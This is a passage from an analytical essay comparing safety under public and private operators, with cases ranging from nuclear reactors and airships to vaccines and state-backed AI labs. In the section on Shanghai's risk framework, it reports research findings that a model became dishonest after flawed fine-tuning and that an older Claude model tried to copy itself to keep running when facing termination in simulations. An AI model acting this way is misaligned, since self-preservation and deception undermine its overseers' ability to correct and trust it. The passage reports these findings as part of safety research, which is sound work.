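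Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at reactors they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that all reactors shared. To use invented numbers, if incidents fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be (0.5 − 1.0) − (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.2 incidents a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

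Hausman used four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four improved after the sales, though such events are rare and the estimates were imprecise. The reactors also produced considerably more electricity, so the improvements did not come from running them less.

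In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that profit encouraged the new owners to be careful. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day offline costs its owner a lot of money, and a safety incident can shut it down for a long time. A utility that recovered its costs through regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales did not cause the obvious decline in safety that critics had feared. But with events this rare, a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

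Most of the sellers were private too, so none of this tests state ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) defines the sales as transfers from investor-owned utilities to independent producers. Hausman's results therefore show what happened when private operators came under more market pressure. They count against the view that such pressure must make a company less safe, which is one of the main arguments for state-backed AI labs.

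However, Hausman's explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep running a faulty reactor for profit. AI companies have no comparable inspector, and a model that has missed a safety test keeps earning money. Hausman also warns that an owner might skip repairs on a plant that will soon close permanently, since there are few future profits to protect. An AI company that is running out of cash is in a similar position.

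Two other studies of reactors suggest that regulators matter a great deal. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that spent 10 per cent longer under review for an operating licence later had about 4 per cent fewer reportable safety events. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) finds that opening electricity markets had very different effects on the reliability of reactors in different countries around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

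### Chinese companies run by former officials

Many state-backed AI labs are companies with political connections, so a study of Chinese industry is especially relevant. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) examined workplace deaths at 276 listed companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. Between 2008 and 2013, 1,332 workers died at these companies. Fisman and Wang counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city or held a government post of at least that rank.

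Connected companies tend to be larger, so Fisman and Wang looked separately at companies that gained or lost a connection when an executive arrived or left. Every row of the table after the first covers only those companies.

| Measure | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year, all companies | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 0.099 | 0.039 |
| Press report of a major safety violation, in years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
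| Press report of a major safety violation, in years with a death | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Fined for pollution during the year | 7.1% | 17.1% |

After controlling for size, profits, industry and province, Fisman and Wang conclude that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high as at unconnected ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their 2013 draft put it at five times.

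A company's political connections mattered more than the state's share of its ownership. After Fisman and Wang applied their controls, the state's share had no clear relationship with the death rate, although it was associated with more deaths on some of their other measures. This is a reason to ask who runs a state-backed AI lab and what political connections they have, as well as who owns it.

Companies choose their executives, so the connections may not have caused the deaths. A company planning dangerous work might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences. But connected companies' shares fell by up to 9 per cent relative to those of unconnected companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, which suggests that investors didn't expect connections to give much protection. Connected companies might also find it easier to hide deaths, but that would make the true difference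 in deaths larger.

Some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" laws, which barred officials who missed safety targets from promotion. In provinces that did so during the study, the death rate after the law fell by 86 per cent at connected companies and by 30 per cent at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across the country anyway, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. Connected companies were also less likely than others to pay pollution fines where these laws applied, and Fisman and Wang suspect that the companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

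### How rare punishment changes the decision

In the earlier invented example, skipping the tests gained the lab 5 but added a 1 per cent risk of an accident. When L, the lab's own loss from an accident, was 600, its expected loss from skipping was 6, so it ran the tests. Suppose L consists entirely of fines, and a public lab is 20 per cent less likely to pay them, as public polluters were. Its L is then 480 and its expected loss is 4.8, which is less than the gain of 5, so it skips the tests.

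I chose those numbers to make the decision close. If the lab had gained only 2 by skipping, a 20 per cent discount on fines would not have changed its decision. That may be one reason the differences between public and private operators are modest.

Fisman and Wang also found that connected companies lost money after a fatal accident, and that many of their well-connected executives left. But in 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection after a death, the executive took a senior job at another company. L was therefore large for the company but small for the person making the decisions. A minister who moves to another department before a national model causes trouble would be in a similar position.

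The companies' connections seem to have protected them mainly from inspections before an accident. Inspections add to the expected cost of skipping a step, as penalties do for American nuclear contractors. If a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of catching the lab and would fine it 30, skipping the tests adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 to its expected cost. The public lab in the example would then face a total of 4.8 + 3 = 7.8, so it would run the tests. An AI lab whose backers can keep inspectors away loses that added reason to be careful.

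In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, public operators break rules both because they expect lenient punishment and because they gain more from skipping compliance. The second reason may matter more, since the evidence on enforcement is uneven. Money saved on testing is worth more to a manager who would otherwise have to ask a legislature for it. A larger budget would help a public lab that can't afford its tests, but it wouldn't change the behavior of one that expects to get away with skipping them. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, therefore suggest both subsidies for compliance and changes to regulators' incentives.

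Separating the regulator from the sponsor should also help. China's coal ministry was once responsible for both increasing output and keeping miners safe, and the government created a separate work safety agency in 2001 partly to end that conflict. But local officials who wanted growth still had a lot of influence over enforcement. A science ministry that both sponsored and policed a national AI model would face the same conflict as the coal ministry.

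### From routine violations to catastrophes and AI labs

The American results don't contradict the economic model in which private owners cut costs at the expense of quality. That model is about quality that a contract can't specify, whereas the law specifies how often a utility must test its water, and an inspector can count the missing samples. Private labs could still be worse at the parts of safety work that are hard to measure this way.

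Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful way to compare public and private operators. Suppose that each reactor in one group of 50 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and that the chance is twice as high in another group of 50. Over ten years, the safer group has about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the more dangerous group has about a 90 per cent chance, so probably neither group would have one.

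Researchers therefore study small incidents and hope that these indicate the risk of large ones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* gives some support for this, noting that lesser incidents often reveal conditions that can lead to serious accidents, as the foam strikes did before NASA lost Columbia.

An owner's incentive to prevent minor incidents can differ from its incentive to prevent a disaster. A reactor's owner pays for a week's shutdown in full, while the law limits what it would pay after a catastrophe. Market pressure could therefore reduce minor incidents without making the owner spend enough on preventing a disaster. Hausman similarly says that limited liability leaves private incentives inadequate.

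Research labs also do different work from utilities. A water utility repeats the same tests for decades under rules based on long experience, while an AI lab often has to invent the test. Its staff may not know that they have missed something, and regulators can't record a violation if the rule doesn't exist yet. A town's water utility also doesn't have to worry, as an AI lab might, that a rival will get there first. Reactor owners compete on price and output, but they can't win the whole market by starting up a month early.

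## Races between public and private developers: airships, the genome and Covid-19 vaccines

Unlike utilities, some public teams and companies raced directly against each other to build airships in the 1920s, sequence the human genome in the 1990s and make Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

### R100 and R101

In 1924 Britain's first Labour government ordered two giant airships, which it hoped would carry passengers and mail across the empire. A subsidiary of the arms company Vickers built R100 at Howden in Yorkshire for a fixed price. The Air Ministry built R101 itself, at its Royal Airship Works in Cardington. The two became known as the capitalist and the socialist airship (Gratton, 2015, *Flight Testing the Titanic*). These names exaggerate the contrast, because the government paid for both ships and the same senior officials oversaw both ships' flight trials.

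Both ships first flew late in 1929, and both were too heavy. R100 could lift about 54 tons beyond its own weight and R101 only 35, according to Bester's *Nevil Shute*. The engines explain part of the gap. R101's diesel engines and their equipment weighed more than 17 tons, while R100's petrol engines weighed less than 9, according to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), a review of letters, diaries and official files. The ministry had asked for diesel because petrol vapour might catch fire in the tropics, but it exempted R100, which would fly only to Canada. So a safety rule helped to make R101 too heavy to reach India, and attempts to fix this created new dangers.

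Engineers at Cardington first enlarged the ship's hydrogen bags. The bigger bags rubbed against sharp parts of the girders, and by July 1930 the chief designer, Vincent Richmond, was finding many holes in them. His staff padded the girders. That summer they also lengthened the ship by 45 feet to make room for another bag.

The ministry's inspector at Cardington thought the padding inadequate, and on 3 July he refused to recommend an extension of R101's permit to fly. He bypassed his immediate superior and wrote to the director of inspection, who knew little about airships and asked Reginald Colmore, the head of the airship programme, for his view. Colmore replied that padding was a satisfactory way to prevent holes, and the director dropped the matter. The padding may well have helped, since R101 seems to have leaked much less afterwards. But the inspector was supposed to act as a check on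 Colmore's programme, and the director had in effect let Colmore decide whether the inspector was right.

Lord Thomson, the air minister, set the date for R101's flight to India. In 1929 he had publicly promised not to press anyone to attempt a long flight before everything was ready. The following summer he insisted on keeping to the programme for India, "as I have made my plans accordingly", in a minute quoted in the Press Association's *Denial of Undue Haste*. British Wireless' *Airship R101 Crash* reports that he wanted R101 ready by the last week of September, even if that meant abandoning the Canadian flight. Leaders from across the empire were due to confer in London that October, and Thomson hoped to fly to India and return before they left. Gratton adds that the prime minister had hinted at making him viceroy of India.

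R101's captain, Carmichael Irwin, had planned a 24-hour trial of the lengthened ship, partly at high speed, followed by a full structural inspection. The trial began on 1 October and lasted 16 hours and 51 minutes, in good weather. A faulty oil cooler ruled out full speed, and nobody carried out the inspection. Thomson does not seem to have ordered any of this. British Official Wireless' *The Trial Flight* reports that Cardington's experts suggested the shorter trial because they knew he was anxious to leave and they wanted more time to prepare the ship. NASA staff later found ways to save days before a shuttle deadline in much the same way.

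An outside expert, Professor Leonard Bairstow, reported on 1 October that the lengthened ship met the airworthiness requirements, according to the United Press Association's *R101 Disaster*, but he was relying on information from Cardington and the trial had barely started. The ministry issued a certificate of airworthiness the next day. Hugh Dowding, who had been supervising the programme for about a month and had no practical experience of airships, suggested a full-power trial before the ship left for India (United Press Association, *Airship Inquiry*). He settled for one early in the flight itself, when the ship could still turn back, but it seems never to have taken place.

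R101 left on the evening of 4 October in worsening weather with 54 people on board. Soon after 2 a.m. the next morning, it hit the ground near Beauvais in northern France and burned. The crash killed 48 people, including Thomson, Colmore, Richmond and Irwin. An official inquiry under Sir John Simon blamed a loss of gas from the front of the ship, probably after the outer cover tore. Part of the cover there was old fabric that Cardington had reinforced instead of replacing.

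How much the deadline contributed is uncertain. Seven more hours in good weather might not have exposed a weak cover, though a high-speed run or a proper inspection would have been more likely to. The deadline's clearest effect may have come on the last evening, when the officers could have waited 12 or 24 hours for better weather. Davison lists eleven causes of the scheme's failure. They include Thomson's ambition and the missing full-speed trial, but also a shortage of experienced officers and a change of watch just before the ship began to dive.

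Several people had objected to the flight, but none of them could stop it. Sir Sefton Brancker, the director of civil aviation, advised against it without more testing, then joined the flight and died on it. Irwin won a day's delay so that his crew could prepare and rest. Gratton finds that officials softened the warnings at each level, so that Thomson heard mild concern at most. One of Simon's two assessors, John Moore-Brabazon, wrote in private notes that the ministry needed somebody strong and independent enough to veto a project that was politically desirable but technically unready. He put the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" first on his list of what to blame.

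The simple rule for skipping a step doesn't explain R101 very well. Most of the officials who approved the flight were on board, so L, their own loss from an accident, included their lives. They can't have thought the danger was large. Maurice Dean, then a young official at the ministry, remembered safety as the one thing nobody worried about. A personal stake is a poor safeguard when people badly underestimate Δr, the added chance of an accident. R101's trial had been shortened, so the officials lacked evidence that might have corrected their estimate.

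The publicly funded airship programme was also under pressure to show results quickly. According to the Evening Post's *Inquiry Ends* (1930), a witness told the inquiry that nobody could ask the Treasury for more money until the airships had done some flying. A start-up that needs a demonstration before its next funding round is in a similar position. The aviation historian Peter Masefield later learned that the Treasury had been about to provide more money anyway, so Cardington may have been hurrying partly because of a threat that didn't exist.

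### Nevil Shute's verdict and the case against it

Nevil Shute Norway, later famous as the novelist Nevil Shute, was R100's chief calculator and then its deputy chief engineer. *The Airship Venture* (Norway, 1933) treats the two ships as a test of "capitalism versus state enterprise". Norway was fairly even-handed at that stage. He wrote that his own team had too little money for research, while Cardington had plenty but couldn't drop an idea once it had spent public money on it. R100's designers kept changing their minds about engines until they settled on ordinary petrol ones. Richmond asked to switch to petrol engines a few months before R101 first flew, but his superiors refused.

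Shute's autobiography, *Slide Rule* (1954), is much harsher. The encyclopaedia article *Nevil Shute* quotes its conclusion that government officials are "totally ineffective in engineering development", and that the system was to blame rather than the men at Cardington. Bester reports that Shute also complained that the flight trials were unprofessional and that the design lacked independent checks.

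Shute was not a neutral witness, since he had spent six years on the rival ship and lost his job after R101 crashed. He also got some facts wrong, including his claim that the two designers never corresponded about their common problems. Davison prints letters from 1927 in which Richmond sends R100's designer, Barnes Wallis, the details of a new gas valve and Wallis thanks him. A biography that Davison quotes says Wallis generally turned down Cardington's offers to exchange information, to protect his company's commercial secrets. In this race the state team was more open than the private one. R101 also had some outside checks, as Bairstow's work shows, but they were too weak.

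R100 was also less safe than Shute's readers might suppose. It flew to Montreal and back in the summer of 1930. Bester calls both crossings uneventful, but Davison calls the outward flight hazardous. Violent turbulence ripped the fabric on the fins, the crew had to repair it in the air, and an inexperienced man at the controls nearly flew the ship into the sea. Shute admitted in 1933 that neither airship should have attempted a long flight so early, and that R100 "got away with it". Masefield thought R100 would probably not have survived the weather that R101 met over France.

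The company expected to lose money on its fixed-price contract, so it bought as little equipment as possible and built R100 in a damp, unheated shed where the metal corroded. After faulty material was found in the structure in 1927, Wallis set up a committee, which recommended changes to the inspection department. He complained that the managing director, Dennistoun Burney, never discussed the report with him and then tried to hire a chief inspector who had never worked in a factory. Wallis threatened to resign over the appointment. This is only his side of the story, and the company could also be careful. When Wallis decided to revarnish the whole structure against corrosion, it paid thirty men for three months to do the work.

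One comparison still favours the private airship, R100. Moore-Brabazon noted that it had to pass contract trials of a kind that the state-built R101 never faced. The ministry tested a supplier's airship before accepting it, but no outside customer tested the ministry's own. As with publicly owned polluters in the United States, the remedy is to separate the inspector from the builder, which does not necessarily require giving the work to a company.

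The contest also shows how one developer's accident can harm a careful or lucky rival. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, MacDonald told the House of Commons that the loss of R101 obliged the government to review its whole airship policy. In 1931 the government ended the programme and scrapped R100, the rival airship.

### The human genome

US public agencies, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity) and research centres in several other countries began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish it in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Within months the public project had moved its finishing date to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In March 1999 it brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000.

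The public scientists had no revenue to lose, but competition still made them hurry, partly because they valued openness. They released their data within a day, free of charge, and feared that Celera would patent genes and charge for access. Their prestige and future funding were also at stake, since members of Congress were asking why taxpayers should pay for something a company would soon finish.

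Both teams lowered their standards. The public project published a draft with about 150,000 gaps before returning to the slower work of completing it. Celera had planned to read each stretch of DNA about ten times on average but stopped at about five and supplemented its data with the public project's. Scientists could object openly to either plan, and many did. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, warned Congress in 1998 that Celera's method would leave more than 100,000 serious gaps.

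President Clinton announced the two drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000, although neither was complete. John Sulston, who led the British sequencing effort, later wrote that the organisers chose the day because Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, were both free. The premature announcement did little harm, because nobody's safety depended on the draft, scientists could see the gaps, and the public teams kept working until they finished in April 2003. By 2004 only 341 gaps remained. A lab that rushes out a rough AI model can also improve it later, but people will have used it by then.

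### Vaccines before the large trials

On 11 August 2020, President Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine. The Gamaleya centre, a research institute under the health ministry, had developed the vaccine, and the same ministry registered it. The state investment fund that backed the vaccine and marketed it abroad named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

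Gamaleya had tested Sputnik V on 76 volunteers but had not begun a phase 3 trial, in which researchers give thousands of people a vaccine and thousands of others a placebo, then compare how many in each group fall ill. The day before the announcement, an association of organisations that run clinical trials in Russia asked the ministry to wait for phase 3 results, but it could not force the ministry to do so.

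Small trials can miss common side effects as well as rare ones. If none of n people suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That upper limit is about 4 per cent for 76 people and 1 in 5,000 for 15,000 vaccinated people. Even the larger trial would not reveal a side effect that affects one person in several hundred thousand, such as the dangerous blood clots that doctors found after millions of people had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Large trials are also the main way to learn whether a vaccine works.

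China had started even earlier. In June 2020 its military approved a vaccine that its own medical academy had developed with the company CanSino. In July the government began giving other experimental vaccines to workers it considered at high risk, including medical staff, under an emergency provision of its vaccine law. By November nearly a million people had received vaccines from state-owned Sinopharm this way. Sinovac, a private company, also took part and offered its vaccine to employees and their families. Large trials were under way abroad, because China had too few infections to run them at home.

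| Vaccine | Developer | First permission for use outside trials | First results from a large trial | Efficacy later published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CanSino | Company with a Chinese military academy | June 2020 | February 2021 | 58% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | Chinese state-owned company | July 2020 | December 2020 | 78% |
| Sinovac | Private Chinese company | July 2020 | December 2020 | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |
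| Sputnik V | Russian state institute | August 2020 | November 2020 | 92% |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Private American and German companies | December 2020 | November 2020 | 95% |
| Moderna | Private company with a US government institute | December 2020 | November 2020 | 94% |

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduced the risk of falling ill in its trial. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the trials took place in different countries and counted illness differently. The dates are easier to compare. Russian and Chinese developers made every vaccine in the table that people could get before its large-trial results were out, and one of those developers was a private company. Early use seems to have depended more on which government was allowing it than on who owned the developer.

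In Germany, by contrast, the vaccine company CureVac waited for the results of its large trial even though the government had bought about 23 per cent of the company in June 2020. The trial found an efficacy of only 48 per cent, and CureVac withdrew its application for approval in 2021.

### The nine companies' pledge

The United States had a political deadline too. President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November 2020. On 22 August he accused officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, of trying to delay progress until after the vote. A few days later the federal government asked states to be ready to distribute a vaccine by 1 November.

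On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Several of the companies had taken large sums from the US government, so their vaccine projects weren't purely private. The same day, news emerged that AstraZeneca had paused its trials to investigate a participant's unexplained illness.

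The FDA then proposed a rule that directly affected the timetable, requiring half of the participants in a trial to be at least two months past their last dose before a company applied for emergency authorisation. The agency reasoned that most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the rule for around two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published it anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House gave way. Trump called the rule a political hit job.

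Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had been predicting a result in October. After the rule appeared, he said the company would not apply for authorisation before the third week of November. Pfizer also agreed with the FDA to drop its earliest planned analysis, which would have come after only 32 cases of Covid-19. It announced its first result, based on 94 cases, on 9 November, six days after the election. It applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December.

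By mid-November more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day, and starting vaccinations earlier could have protected some of them. But doses were still scarce, so a few weeks' delay led to fewer deaths than it would have with a full supply. The FDA also had to consider how many people would refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. In a Pew survey that September, 51 per cent of American adults said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated, down from 72 per cent in May.

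The companies probably gave up little by signing, because the FDA had already said in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective, and a company that applied without phase 3 results would probably have failed. In the rule for skipping a step, a firm regulator makes Δp close to zero, because skipping the trial no longer improves the chance of success. The pledge mattered more as protection for the regulator. A president might press the FDA to authorise a vaccine early, but the agency couldn't authorise one that no company had submitted.

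Public trust affected V, the value of success. A company gains little from being first with a vaccine that half the population refuses, and Pfizer and Merck also had dozens of other medicines whose sales depended on doctors' trust. Lawsuits probably mattered less. A US government declaration in March 2020 shielded Covid-19 vaccine makers from most injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and many other governments agreed to cover the cost of claims. Liability normally gives drug companies a strong reason to be careful, but these companies still held back after governments had removed much of it.

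American government officials also resisted the rush. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, said in August that he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine before it was shown to work. He could make that threat because his job was to evaluate vaccines rather than deliver one. In Russia the health ministry oversaw both the vaccine's developer and its approval, so an official who acted on the same doubts would have been holding up his own ministry's vaccine.

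The pledge didn't make every company careful. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79 per cent from its American trial. Within a day, the board monitoring the trial's data complained to the government that the company might have used outdated figures, and AstraZeneca lowered the number to 76 per cent. The board caught the problem because it had the data and was independent of the company.

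### When a skipped step turns out well

In February 2021 Sputnik V's developers published interim phase 3 results in *The Lancet*. Covid-19 had affected 16 of 14,964 people in the vaccine group (about 0.11 per cent) and 62 of 4,902 in the placebo group (about 1.26 per cent), so the vaccine appeared to prevent roughly 92 per cent of cases. The researchers attributed no serious side effects to the vaccine. Use before November 2020 had also been narrower than the August announcement implied, since Russia didn't begin mass vaccination until December.

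Enrico Bucci, an Italian biologist, and several colleagues first noticed suspicious repetitions in the results of the small trials. In May 2021 they also pointed out numbers in the phase 3 report that did not add up and complained that the developers would not share the underlying data. The developers said the discrepancies were typing errors and that regulators had the data they needed. In 2022 another group calculated that the efficacy figures for different age groups were more alike than would normally happen by chance.

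Independent evidence suggests that Sputnik V worked, even if the trial report was unreliable. A Hungarian study of several million people in 2021 estimated that the vaccine was about 86 per cent effective against infection and 98 per cent against death, similar to Pfizer's. But neither the European Union's regulator nor the World Health Organization ever approved it. In a Russian poll in early 2021, 62 per cent of respondents said they didn't want it. The hasty registration probably added to that distrust, but it can't explain all of it.

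A good result doesn't show that the decision was sound. Suppose that three out of four vaccines that do well in small trials also succeed in large ones. A government that skips the large trial will then look right three times in four, and each success will make the next large trial easier to skip. Russia had a worse experience with EpiVacCorona, a vaccine from another state institute, which it registered in October 2020 after trials on about 100 people. Participants in the later phase 3 trial organised their own antibody tests and reported that many of them had no detectable protection. People who rely on a vaccine that doesn't work may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

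The pledge is an attractive precedent for AI companies, which decided separately to delay in the autumn of 2026, but it depended on conditions that they mostly lack. The vaccine makers already had a regulator to apply to, so anyone could see whether a company had broken its word, and they agreed on what a successful trial would look like. In most places, a company can release an AI model without asking anyone's permission, and nobody can yet measure in a trial how many disasters a safety test prevented. State-backed labs would also have to sign an AI pledge, and the state-backed vaccine developers Gamaleya and Sinopharm were not among the nine that signed the vaccine one.

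## What state-backed AI labs have done about safety so far

Most AI releases don't need a regulator's approval, so outsiders have to judge labs by what they do and publish. It helps to know what each lab tested before a release, what it published, whether anyone else could check the results, and whether it ever held a model back. Of the state-backed labs considered here, the Swiss team behind Apertus has left the fullest record.

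### What the Swiss team published and tested

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released the first Apertus language models in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the data preparation scripts, the training code, the tests and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Outside researchers can use the checkpoints to study when an unsafe behaviour first appears. The team also runs a public website for such studies, including ones with negative results.

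The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades one part of this openness, the training-data summaries that developers of general-purpose models must publish under EU rules. In March 2026 it gave the Apertus summary 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness, the highest marks in its initial research. But the grades cover only the summary, so a lab could earn them without running any safety tests.

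The Swiss team ran standard safety benchmarks on the first version of its model and manually tested high-risk subjects, including weapons and medical disinformation. It saw room for improvement but found no issue that "would have warranted the delay of the model release".

The team chose not to train that version to withstand deliberate attempts to get round its refusals. It left this to the safeguards that organisations add when they deploy a model, such as filters on questions and answers. It reasoned that anyone who downloads an open model can train its refusals away, and that a model which refuses too much is less useful.

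The first reason is a good one when it comes to determined attackers. But most chatbot users never retrain the model, and this choice leaves them with whatever protection the deployer provides. I wouldn't call it a clear case of cutting corners, because the team argued for it on principle and gave no sign of wanting to save time. But the team did pass the work of protecting users on to organisations that may have less money and expertise.

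The team did more safety work itself for Apertus 1.5, which the supercomputing centre CSCS released with the two universities on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). It evaluated every release candidate by hand, and a single risk that was both likely and serious would have been enough to block one. The head of safety and security then recommended whether to release the model. According to EPFL's technical report, the evaluators also tested what the models could do with their safeguards removed, which is the right test if anyone can remove them.

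Three outside organisations had early access to the models. One, the company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, found them of limited use for cyberattacks and much less useful than other common open models. The other two, the Cyber-Defence Campus and Spiez Laboratory, belong to the Swiss defence ministry. They provide an outside check because they don't answer to the universities, but they are part of the government that funds much of the universities' work.

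The team judged the models safe to release after testing them in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. In Serbian, which many people in Switzerland speak, the models refused harmful requests less often and did not reliably warn users about harmful health advice. The team acknowledged the problem and left it for later versions, as a company with a launch date might have done.

The full technical report also came late. In the model card for the smaller version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promised benchmark results "in the coming weeks", and the report appeared in October. Critics of commercial labs often take a late report, like the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a sign of competitive pressure. The Swiss case suggests a lab with no investors can also publish late, perhaps because a report of more than 130 pages takes a long time to write.

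### The United Nations audit

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) tested how the decision to leave some safeguards to deployers works in practice. It built a system in which Apertus answers questions using World Bank documents, and audited it with EPFL before opening it to the public. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared this system with OpenAI's GPT-5 connected to the same documents in the same way.

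| What the audit measured | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests carried out, on the more complete count | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Questions on unrelated subjects that the system declined | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Relevant questions without an answer in the documents that it declined | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers to questions about a single document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers to questions that often required several documents | 58.5% | 85.7% |
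| False claims in a question that it failed to correct | 92.7% | 81.8% |

Apertus did worse on every row, and the gap was widest when it should have declined to answer. Some of its responses contained a statement that the documents didn't have the answer, followed by an invented answer. These are mostly reliability failures rather than failures to prevent misuse, but people may act on a wrong figure if a UN system gives it to them.

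The audit's headline figure for harmful requests was lower, at 2.2 per cent, or 7 of Apertus's 320 responses. But the standard scoring software behind that figure failed on 47.5 per cent of the responses because they were too long. It flagged roughly 4 per cent of the 168 or so it could score. A second AI model, which could handle the long responses, flagged 41 of the 320, or 12.8 per cent.

Dandapani and colleagues also compare the 2.2 per cent with a rate of 31.9 per cent for direct requests to Apertus without the UN system, and see a tenfold improvement. But in the Swiss technical report, 31.9 per cent is the overall rate, which includes attempts to get round the model's refusals. The rate for direct requests was 10.3 per cent. The second count of 12.8 per cent is no improvement on that, though different scorers produced the two figures.

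The audit describes itself as independent. EPFL (2026) announced it as a joint evaluation, which is more accurate, because its authors include Martin Jaggi, a leader of the Apertus project, and Bettina Messmer, a member of its core team. Still, they published results in which their model did worse than a competitor's on nearly every measure. This is some evidence that a lab without sales to protect is freer to publish unfavorable results.

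The paper's conclusion is more favorable to Apertus than its results are. It attributes the gaps to immature safeguards around the model, not to the model itself. But GPT-5 used the same retrieval system, so much of the difference probably comes from the models themselves, including the safety training OpenAI builds into its own. The paper reasonably describes GPT-5 as a ceiling and not a target, since OpenAI has invested far more in such training.

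In this case the deployer tested the system before the public could use it, as the Swiss team had hoped. Other deployers may be less thorough. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the project team knows of at least 70 deployments, and few of the organisations behind them are likely to have a university laboratory to help them.

### Shanghai's framework for other people's models

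The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has gone further than the Swiss team in writing down when a developer should stop. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can put a green model into routine use and keep monitoring it, while a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

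*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied these zones to 18 models across seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, but none were for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. For biological and chemical risks, the lab couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most of the models. It also warned that newer models were scoring worse on safety in three of the seven areas.

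Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with newer models and harder tests. They found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if only 1 to 5 per cent of the examples in its additional training were flawed. In a simulation, one older Claude model tried to keep itself running elsewhere in 70 per cent of trials when it faced termination, but never under normal conditions. Of the remedies they tested, one form of training reduced how far models changed their opinions under manipulation by up to 62 per cent, but reminding AI agents about safety gave only superficial protection.

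The update covers five of the original seven risks and includes no new tests for biological and chemical weapons, where the 2025 results were least certain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers might get more out of a model than their tests did, and that in some areas they have no studies of how much a model helps real people do harm. Reviewers found a similar gap at the leading companies.

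Both reports list models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from the laboratory itself, although it develops a well-known family of models called Intern. The reports are useful outside reviews of commercial labs, and I would like to see more state-backed labs do this kind of work. However, they contain very little information about how the laboratory treats its own releases.

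It is unclear whether the framework binds those releases. Liu and colleagues write that the laboratory's philosophy is to advance safety in step with capability, which they call the "AI-45° Law" after the diagonal line on a graph of the two. This philosophy doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. The laboratory could settle the question by publishing the zone of each of its own models before release and naming who would withhold a model in the red zone.

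At least one Chinese company has since published a framework too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out an approach for models whose weights anyone can download. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and had received an F for risk assessment in July's safety index. The other five work for Concordia AI, which had also helped to write the Shanghai framework. Because the same organisation helped both a state laboratory and a company, the existence of their frameworks is poor evidence about the effect of ownership.

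### The Emirati labs

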